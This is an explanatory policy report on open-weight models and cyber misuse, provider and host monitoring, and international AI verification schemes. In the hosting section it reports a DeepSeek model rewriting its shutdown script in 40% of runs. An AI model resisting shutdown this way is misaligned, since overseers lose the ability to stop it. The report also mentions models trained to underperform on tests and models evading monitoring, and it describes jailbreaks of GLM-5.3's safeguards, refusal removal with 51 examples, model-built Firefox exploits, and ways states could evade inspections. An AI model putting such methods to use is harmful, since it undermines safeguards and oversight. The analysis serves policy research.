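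GLM-5.3 built a file-stealing website that worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The experiment shows that an attacker with money for preparation could have carried out these attacks without a closed model, but it is not evidence that anyone did.

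#### Evidence that some attackers stay

The Claude and Google cases show that some capable attackers have used frontier models despite the risk of discovery. One reason may be that skilled groups will accept some risk of a ban to use a better model. An article in Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

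But known cases are a biased sample. Providers look for misuse of their own models and publish what they find, while nobody keeps equivalent records for copies that people run privately. Mishcon de Reya warns that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the best attackers do.

The same bias makes trends hard to interpret. In Anthropic's data, the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. Mishcon de Reya suggests that attackers had moved on to more serious uses. But the figure would also have fallen if attackers had switched to open models, which write convincing emails too.

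Private use also weakens Lambert's argument that the release of GLM-5.3 changed little. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from its intruder and still could not tell which model had produced them. If GLM-5.3 had helped with an attack, the victim might well have been unaware of it.

### What a head start gives defenders

Controlling access can help even if attackers eventually get an equally capable open model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies also require organisations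 to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Without these checks on who can use the models, attackers could have had them on the same day as defenders.

The advantage lasted about five months. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that comparable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports one comparison in which the open model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

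Finding a flaw protects nobody until people install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime. Every flaw that a programme like Glasswing finds in open-source software eventually leads to a public change in the code, which attackers can study with a model such as GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues therefore want developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may be too slow when an attack takes 12 hours to build. A hospital that installs updates every few months is exposed for much longer.

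A head start is most useful to organisations that can repair their software quickly. As the lag between closed and open models shrinks, more of the slower organisations will still be vulnerable when an equally capable open model appears.

### Hardware and hosting providers

Few criminals own enough data-centre chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but they can rent chips or pay a hosting provider to run it.

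A cloud company that rents out chips normally knows how much computing a customer uses but does not read the prompts. A hosting provider receives every prompt and could filter, log and investigate it as a closed provider does. Paying a host is easier for the customer than renting chips, and at DeepSeek's advertised prices a long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost little more than a dollar. Expensive hardware may therefore mainly send attackers to companies that could monitor them. This effect weakens as models small enough to run on a home computer improve.

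Filters on a hosting service can also reduce harm that no user intended. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without provider filters and in 12% with them. Ordinary customers don't want a model to resist shutdown and have no reason to avoid a filter that makes this less likely, so the substitution argument does not apply to this benefit. But a business that runs the model on its own servers, perhaps to save money or protect its data, has to add its own filter. Even with filters, 12% is a high rate for an agent that controls important systems.

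Hosts can use filters developed by others. The French company Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web.

Hosts have done poorly at stopping deliberate misuse. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks did not trigger safeguards or refusals at any of the providers it used, including Z.ai. Yet Z.ai had said in August that GLM-5.3 came with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). The researchers had described their task as a security exercise, which may have made it look legitimate, but a real attacker could describe an attack the same way.

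Anthropic's tests also suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but Epoch AI's experience also suggests that the safeguards are weak. A host that relies on a model's own refusals may also start with less protection than a closed provider. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison, although GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

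Even a careful host has less power than a closed provider because other companies can offer the same model. A user banned from Claude has to switch to a different model or find a way back in, perhaps through a reseller, but someone banned by one host of GLM-5.3 can open an account with another and send the same prompts. Hosts could make this harder by sharing information about banned customers, and some proposals would forbid hosts from offering the most dangerous models. Determined attackers would then have to rent chips and set up the model themselves. That takes more money and skill, and would probably deter some of the attackers in the NCSC's account, who chose their methods largely because they were cheap.

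### Data that would show how far attackers switch

A useful incident record would identify the model and whether it ran on its developer's service, through a reseller, at a hosting provider or on the attacker's own machines. It would also include whether another provider had already refused or banned the attacker, and whether an older open model would have been enough for the attack. Victims can seldom get these details from their own logs. Providers and hosts have some of them, and police may find a copy of a model on a computer they seize. To combine these records, the companies would have to share customer information, at least with a trusted investigator.

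The most direct test of provider monitoring would be to follow attackers after a ban. Suppose closed providers ban 100 groups, and security companies then watch the servers and methods those groups are known to use. If 60 groups carry on at the same pace with open models, the bans achieved little against those 60. If most groups stop or slow down a lot, monitoring achieves more than the substitution argument implies. Investigators would need to allow for groups that change their methods and so only appear to have stopped.

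New open-weight releases offer another way to test whether attackers are switching to open models. Closed providers could sort the misuse they detect by difficulty and compare the weeks before and after each release. If attackers are switching, attempts at tasks the new open model can handle should fall, while attempts at harder tasks should stay about the same. A fall in both would suggest another cause, such as stricter filters. Anthropic could start by checking whether the 8.6% fall in its phishing data came soon after a strong open-weight release or built up gradually over the year.

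## How proposed international verification schemes work

States can already check parts of an AI agreement by counting chips, inspecting data centres and interviewing staff. They cannot yet confirm what the chips are computing without exposing secrets, and the tools to do this would take roughly one to five years to build. The leading proposals focus on large collections of chips. Their checks on what happens to a model after training work only if its weights stay in known locations.

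### What states might promise

Under an agreement, each state could promise to declare where its AI chips are, and to keep its training runs below a compute threshold or seek approval for larger ones. It could also promise to test its models for dangerous abilities, report the results honestly, and deploy only models that pass.

Three technical proposals explain how a rival state could check these promises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how to locate chips, rule out large training runs and authenticate evaluations. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that later drafted a full agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from RAND, describes six largely independent "layers", or ways of checking compliance. *Verification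 for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report led from Oxford, examines which agreements states could verify now and which would need years of preparation.

All three proposals assume determined attempts to cheat. Scher and Thiergart consider a government that might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. They aim to make evasion so difficult that a forbidden training run would take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would.

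Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They judge that rules about what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies want to keep secret.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that what a state declares is true and within the rules, and that the state has left nothing out. A cheating state will choose whichever route is least likely to get it caught. If inspectors have a 99% chance of spotting a false training record but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will hide a data centre, and the scheme will have only about a 30% chance of catching it.

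### Finding the chips

The simplest check needs no new technology. Each state lists its AI data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors visit, count the chips and compare their identification numbers with the list. The inspectors see the hardware but no code or weights. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could start inspections within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use, but warns that they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. Cameras that record any attempt to tamper with them could cover the time between visits.

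Chips could also report their location remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a different chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version would take two to four years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still classes the method as novel, and suggests using export controls to test tools that an international agreement might need later.

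New chips are relatively easy to follow because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could therefore track chips from the factory to the data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed schemes and cites Epoch AI's attempt to map the world's data centres from public sources. Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could name the company that owned 15.7 million of them, but knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. States would locate more chips if they declared their sites and used their intelligence services, since Epoch looked only for large facilities.

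Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if the compute threshold falls. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones would keep working for longer.

### Checking what the chips do

An inspector who has found a chip still has to work out whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. Both tasks consist of the same basic arithmetic, but the proposals offer several ways to tell them apart.

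One proposed method is to repeat part of the training. The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the code, the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the weights. Trusted computers then re-run randomly chosen segments and compare the results with the snapshots. This can happen in a facility that both states helped to build and secure, so that only the result of the check leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take one to five years to develop. The main difficulty is getting computers that both states trust, because neither will hand over its most valuable code without them.

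Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, whereas a group of chips answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The owner could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model. States could set this up in less than a year without showing anyone their code. However, the limits might also block legitimate work on images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat them.

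Power use is another clue, but a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it about 20% more slowly. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector see the code once while instruments record the chips' normal pattern of power use. The inspector would then need to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

Baker and colleagues combine such tools into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The table also includes Scher and Thiergart's 2024 time estimates, which assume strong political support.

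| Layer | What the other state learns | What stays secret | Time needed and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, code and data produced a result | The contents of the model, code and data | 2–5 years for new chips; hackers may defeat existing ones |
| Devices that tap the network | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The traffic itself | 1–3 years for secure add-ons; the best versions need redesigned equipment |
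| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | Roughly how much work the chips did, and whether samples of it are genuine | Code and weights | 1–5 years for re-running; sensors are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Matters outside the agreed scope | Under a year; a state may choose loyal staff |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to agreed questions | Matters outside those questions | Under a year; staff may lie convincingly |
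| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Whatever the other state can protect | Already in use; third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the most information, but such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had passed a demanding certification. Inspectors cannot easily repair such faults after the chips are made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

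Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about separate devices placed around the chips. They think these devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems and think precise checks might need one device for every chip, or millions in total. The longer estimates seem more realistic for a system that has to withstand a government's best hackers, since the devices would also need months of testing by people trying to break them.

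Verification methods that rely on people are ready soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses: OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But a secret project could use a small, carefully watched team, and Baker and colleagues warn that it could shrink further as AI does more of the engineering.

### Authenticating evaluations and deployment

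If a state reports that tests show its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, its rival has to know that the tests were sound and were run on that model, not a weaker one.

Inspectors can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the model serving users is identical to the one that was tested, without seeing the weights or code of either. Software computes the fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the weights and code, and altering even one weight changes it. Inspectors record the fingerprint during the tests and compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the developer's servers.

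The tests can run in a sealed part of a chip that processes both sides' data but releases only the result. The developer's weights stay secret, as do the evaluator's questions, so the developer cannot train the model on the answers. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those partners were cooperating, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that could confirm a model's identity between rival states would take one to four years.

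A securely run test can still give an authentic but misleading result. Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, or a developer may deliberately train its model to do badly on the test.

Rules about deployment are harder to check than rules about training, partly because inspectors, like providers, may need to know who sent a request and why. Harack and colleagues suggest that data centres record a fingerprint of every exchange with users. The inspecting state would then pick a random sample for automated checks in the shared facility. The fingerprints would stop the data centre from rewriting the sampled exchanges undetected. These checks cover only computers within the scheme.

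### One training run from declaration to deployment

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and wants to use it for 90 days. Its agreement requires approval for any training run above 10 million chip-hours. The site can supply 43.2 million chip-hours in that time, and the state plans to use 36 million of them for one new model.

Before training starts, inspectors count the chips and install cameras and power sensors. The state puts its training plan, including the data and code, into the shared facility. Software there checks the plan for forbidden material, such as data that would help someone design a biological weapon. If the plan passes, the facility issues a licence that unlocks the chips for that training run.

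*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state could evade inspections that only count chip-hours. The state could develop a banned training method on a small secret cluster, then use it in a large declared run. Inspectors would therefore also need to review the run's code for unfamiliar methods.

During training, monitoring devices record fingerprints of the data and successive snapshots of the weights. Quick automated tests check the unfinished model for dangerous abilities, and the agreement could require the state to stop training if they detect one. More thorough tests have to wait until training ends because they would slow it too much.

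After the 90 days, the state hands the full transcript to the shared facility. The inspecting state now chooses which segments to re-run. If the state faked a fraction f of the segments and the facility re-runs n of them, its chance of hitting at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Faking 5% of the run would free 1.8 million chip-hours for secret work, and re-running 60 segments would give a 95% chance of detecting it. The chance falls to 45% if the state faked 1%. Both figures hold only if a re-run always exposes a fake. Researchers have found ways to forge convincing results, so Baker and colleagues call for extra tests against forgery.

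Inspectors then add up the hours. If testing and serving models took 5 million on top of the 36 million for training, 2.2 million remain unexplained. This is well below the 10 million threshold, but slightly more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Even honest records seldom match exactly. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10 trillion trillion operations on paper may take 15 trillion trillion in practice, and a developer could hide secret work in that difference.

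Meanwhile, interviewers ask engineers whether the chips did anything else. If the answers or the power readings look wrong, the inspecting state can ask for an explanation, investigate the site more closely or demand a temporary pause.

The finished model is evaluated in the shared facility. If it passes, its fingerprint goes on a list of approved models, and the declared data centres may run it. Inspectors keep comparing fingerprints and sampling exchanges while the model is in service. No state could carry out this whole procedure today, although states could already count the chips, install the cameras and interview the staff.

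### Four assumptions behind the proposals

The proposals depend on four assumptions about how states and companies develop AI:

1. **Dangerous training needs large, visible clusters.** Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to "the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months". Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, which "tends to have the largest compute requirements" and is therefore easier to monitor. They doubt that the clusters will stay visible, however. A state could spread a run that needs 100,000 chips over 20 sites with 5,000 each, and they think it would accept a cost increase of 30%. Each site would use about 5 megawatts, half of what satellites can reliably detect. Harack and colleagues design their scheme for this possibility by assuming that scattered training works almost as well. Open release lets people start from a model that someone else has trained.

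2. **Few organisations can do it.** If only a few countries have enough chips, Scher and Thiergart write, "fewer countries are necessary for successful coordination". Baker and colleagues suggest export controls and energy policy to "keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states". But better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so a run that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed roughly 1,000 in 2024. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely and see verification as a way to give defenders time to prepare. Open release gives a model to organisations that could not have trained it.

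3. **Weights stay where their owner declares them.** To monitor every copy of a model, Scher and Thiergart would ensure that "model weights do not leave a particular data center", or at most a few. Harack and colleagues call fine-tuning "nearly impossible to fully govern if model weights are spread widely". Open release spreads them deliberately.

4. **The model that inspectors evaluate is the model in use.** Scher and Thiergart require confidence that "the model being evaluated is the model of interest", and Harack and colleagues would compare fingerprints to prove it. After an open release, people can run altered versions that no inspector has tested.

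Baker and colleagues put small-scale computing outside the main scope of their scheme, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. They acknowledge, however, that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Chip features and network taps might help if the model's weights never left protected hardware. Power sensors probably would not help, because small jobs would fall within their margin of error.

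Scher and Thiergart focus on large training runs and leave out rules for running existing models. They say governments might also have to monitor how models are used, for example when weights can be downloaded, and that governance becomes "much more difficult" once the danger comes from models that already exist. Someone can run a small model on a laptop, which inspectors would not check.

Harack and colleagues cover fine-tuning and small models, but acknowledge that modified open models are much harder to govern than new large ones. Their main remedy is to control where the weights go. They also mention models that resist fine-tuning, a technology they consider unproven. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards, although Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

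## Which verification tasks survive when weights are public

States could still verify limits on training new frontier models after many capable models are public, because that training needs thousands of chips. They could not verify who holds a published model, who runs it or whether anyone has altered it. Publication also makes it easier for a rival state to test a model, because it can examine the weights without asking permission.

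### Detecting large training runs

The verification proposals assume that dangerous training needs large, visible clusters of chips. Publishing weights does not reduce the computing needed to train a new model from scratch. As an illustration, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. A new model that needs 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days:

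10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2,500,000 seconds.

Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding this run. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably spot, and many people would have to build and staff it.

Training runs for near-frontier open models may fall below a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b. Both are below a threshold of 10^25, although either run would have kept 5,000 chips busy for more than two weeks. Developers could also spread a run over many smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that this weakens the assumption that training happens in large clusters, and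 recommends combining chip registries with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

Open release mainly lets people get a model without doing the large training run themselves. A state can therefore watch large clusters to learn whether its rival is building the next frontier model, but not to learn who already has the current ones.

Published weights can also help inspectors find undeclared training runs. Inspectors can compare a new model's size and capabilities with the training runs its home country declared. If none of those runs was large enough to produce the model, they have a reason to look for a hidden one. This check would be rough, because the weights don't show how much text the model was trained on, and distillation can make a model more capable than its own training run would suggest.

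### Counting the developers and the people who alter their models

Verification is easier if only a few organisations can train dangerous models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open-weight models. They come from four Chinese developers (Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba). MiniMax would be a fifth once it publishes M4's weights. A generous count might reach ten by adding OpenAI, Meta, Google, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, whose open models are older, smaller or not yet released.

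Ten developers are few enough to inspect. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities for inspection. The ten developers would need about 70 sites each to match the number of nuclear facilities the agency monitors.

Since the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them, but not everyone who might catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A developer in a third country could shorten that time by starting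 from a published Chinese or American model.

The people who can alter a published model far outnumber the leading laboratories. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users were increasingly uploading their own adaptations. Casper and colleagues note that an open model is often modified several times in different countries, which makes it harder to identify who is responsible for any harm. Inspectors could visit every leading laboratory several times a year, but not everyone who downloads and changes those laboratories' models.

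### Knowing where the weights are

After a model's weights are published, a state's laboratories can report their own copies honestly without knowing who else has one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Large data centres remain one such chokepoint. An agreement could require declared sites to run only approved models, and inspectors could check this whether or not the weights were public. Baker and colleagues warn that looking only at public websites and APIs would miss private operations such as disinformation farms. Inspectors could find such an operation through its hardware if it were large enough. Kimi K3 needs about twenty chips per copy, so a thousand copies would need about 20,000 chips, while a single copy could fit in a small server room.

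Once weights are public, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, so an agreement on open-weight models would have to require the important tests before publication.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A digital fingerprint can still show that a copy of an open model is identical to the tested file. If the fingerprints differ, inspectors learn only that something has changed. A hospital that compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware changes its fingerprint, and so does a criminal who removes its refusals. Inspectors would have to test each altered version to tell harmless changes from dangerous ones.

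Testing the original model still has some value. Tse and colleagues note that many applications share a small number of open base models, so a flaw in one model, such as the ability to evade monitoring, can spread to all the applications built on it. An evaluator who finds such a flaw in the original can warn everyone who has built on it, though nobody can force them to install a corrected version.

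As another safeguard, Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for present-day models after a few years of research. Such training would be useful for a closed model that does much of a laboratory's engineering, but someone with a model's weights could train this refusal away like any other.

### What a compute threshold can still catch

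Suppose someone fine-tunes a published model using 10^21 operations. At the same speed as before, eight chips would finish in about 3.6 days:

10^21 ÷ (8 × 4 × 10^14) = 312,500 seconds.

The model has to fit in the chips' memory, as gpt-oss-120b would but Kimi K3 would not. This fine-tune needs one ten-thousandth of the computation of the 10^25-operation run, so a threshold designed for new frontier models would be far too high to cover it.

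Removing refusals can take even less compute. Far.ai's researchers did it with 51 examples. If that meant training on half a million tokens in total, a generous estimate, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 2 × 10^17 operations, at roughly six operations per weight for each token. That is about 5,000 times fewer than the fine-tune in the illustration.

States could lower the threshold to 10^21, but it would then apply to anyone who used eight chips for half a week. The world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips could form 2.5 million groups of eight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning by the researcher Puri that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many ordinary academic and business projects. A threshold of 10^21 would also miss most attempts to remove a model's refusals.

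Compute thresholds also need regular revision. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^24 in about two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that states will eventually have to supplement compute limits with tests of what models can do.

A compute threshold could still catch an attempt to teach a published model substantial new skills, which can be expensive. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI considered an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. An agreement could set a limit well below that for further training of finished models without affecting most small projects. The limit would not catch training that only unlocks abilities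 the model already has, because that is cheap.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed treaty text of this kind. It aims to prevent superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, which they believe would probably lead to human extinction. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would approve training runs and could exempt safe uses such as medical technology.

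The draft sets a separate limit for post-training, which here includes any further training of a model made before the agreement.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | The 10^21-operation fine-tune |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | A fine-tune 50 times larger |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | New models need approval; post-training is banned | Spending $1 million on further training |
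| Above 10^24 | Banned | A new model trained like gpt-oss-120b |

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Their calculation assumes that the chips use less precise arithmetic and run more than twice as fast as in the illustrations above.

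The paper counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many such models. According to the paper, it is not feasible to stop people from using them, but states can still prevent "large modifications". The limit of 10^23 operations would stop an attacker from modifying a model with a single million-dollar training run. It would not stop anyone from removing refusals, which would require no approval.

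The chip rule may achieve more than intended. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have a total of 1.28 terabytes, too little to hold even a tightly compressed Kimi K3. Anyone who ran it on H100s would therefore need enough of them to fall under the rule. The rule would not cover smaller open models, and it might not cover a large one on slower chips with plenty of memory, because the draft measures only computing power. Rahman recommends adding a limit on memory.

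The draft depends on existing models being safe enough to leave in circulation. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models then available would not obviously speed up work on superintelligence. They warn that if merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures. For a published model, those measures would have to reach every machine that could run it. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. That is far from superintelligence, but it shows how quickly a judgement about the safety of existing models can go out of date.

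#### Limits on research

A cap on computing would weaken each year if researchers kept finding more efficient methods, so the draft also restricts research. States would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. Researchers could not publish, teach or fund anything on the banned list. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

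To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. The small numbers make the plan more practical than it first sounds. But Scher and colleagues admit that a small project with a few researchers and ordinary computers could escape notice.

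Published weights make such projects more useful. A small team can study a near-frontier model, alter it and measure the results without a large company's help. The draft would eventually stop the release of stronger open models by preventing anyone from training them, but people would keep the ones they already had. It calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defends it here only on the grounds that the alternative could kill everyone. A government that put the risk much lower would find it hard to justify this much surveillance of scientists.

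### The case that open weights help verification

Kristy Loke, a researcher who studies China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the US and China. Researchers in any country can download the same file and check it against a common standard. They write that with open weights, "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure between countries is needed."

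Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree that no published model should give a novice useful help with biological weapons. An institute in each country could download a new model, compare file hashes to confirm that both had the same file, and run its own tests without showing the questions to the other institute or the developer. For a closed model, rival states would need a secure shared facility or special chip features that may take years to develop.

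Access to the weights also helps evaluators find hidden abilities. If a developer has trained a model to do badly on tests, evaluators can try to recover the missing performance by fine-tuning it. They can also measure what the model does after someone removes its refusals, which British and American testers could not do with access only to Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3.

China and the United States already do some of this work. Loke and Casper report that a think tank linked to the Chinese government tested 15 leading open programming models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI has tested models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical experts, which could later write joint standards for high-risk open models.

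Open weights make verification easiest after publication, when the most important decision, whether to release the model, has already been made. Testing could prevent harm before then, but only the developer has the weights. If the developer gives them to a foreign government early, that government could copy or leak them. If it refuses, the two sides need a secure testing facility. If they wait until publication, anyone can already download the model.

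Tests run after a model's release can still affect the decision to release the next one. Moonshot, for example, has released a new model roughly every three months. If foreign testers find within a few weeks that one release breaks a joint standard, they can raise the violation before the next release. A government would also know that its rival could check every public model, which gives it a reason to make its labs follow the rules. This is one way frequent releases help verification, provided testers can keep up.

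A laboratory could also publish a model that passes every test and keep a more dangerous one private. The public weights would reveal little about the private model. Baker and colleagues add that states may want to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour, and the weights do not contain a readable record of the data or methods used to produce them.

The two countries would also need to agree on what counts as a failure. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They argue that these models need a different margin of safety because developers can do little after release. Without a common threshold, American and Chinese testers could get identical results from the same file and still disagree about whether its developer should have published it.

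### Fingerprints and provenance

Provenance is the record of where a model came from and how people have changed it. A fingerprint alone is not enough to trace an altered model, but an investigator who has the file can compare its weights with those of known models. Light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so an altered copy tends to resemble its parent more than it resembles unrelated models. A model trained by distillation learns from another model's outputs but has its own weights, which need not resemble the other model's.

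Investigators often don't have the weights file, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, can sometimes still link text or images to their source. But someone who controls the model may be able to remove the pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that people can strip or forge provenance data, and a state could use a forgery to blame a rival's laboratory.

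Even a low error rate produces many false matches when a site hosts millions of models. Suppose 5,000 of the two million models on a download site descend from one that an agreement forbids, and a tracing tool finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 4,500 descendants and almost 20,000 unrelated models, so fewer than one in five matches would be correct. A match would be a reason to examine a model more closely, but not enough to remove it automatically or accuse a government.

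Even a correct match identifies only the model, not the person who used it. If investigators prove that a ransomware gang used an altered GLM-5.3, they still don't know who altered it or whether China broke any promise. They know only that the original came from Z.ai, which was already public.

Gomes treats watermarks and provenance records as ways to assign responsibility after misuse, since they cannot prevent it. They are most useful among people who want to follow the rules. A hosting provider could check a customer's model against a registry before running it, and a company could confirm that nobody had tampered with a model it downloaded. Casper and colleagues list provenance among the unsolved technical problems for open-weight models.

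### Trials and agreements that would settle the question

A realistic trial would hide large and small violations in data centres whose owners had agreed to take part. Over six months, one team could secretly schedule two new training runs of 10^24 operations each and twenty fine-tunes of published models, at 10^21 operations each. At $2 per chip-hour, each large run would cost about $1.4 million and each fine-tune about $1,400. Foreign inspectors would receive the owners' declarations, which would omit the test runs, and use whatever checks are available today.

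If inspectors found the large runs but few of the fine-tunes, states could reasonably rely on limits on training new models but not on limits on altering published ones. Missing the large runs would be much worse, because an agreement on computing would fail even if every developer kept its weights closed. If inspectors found most of the fine-tunes, the case for a lower threshold would be much stronger. The trial would not test whether inspectors could find chips that a state had hidden, so they would need a separate exercise to search for undeclared sites.

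Researchers could test provenance tools more cheaply. One group would alter 100 copies of known open models, try hard to disguise half of them, and mix all 100 with 900 unrelated models. A second group would try to identify each copy's parent. The number of false matches would matter as much as the number of correct ones.

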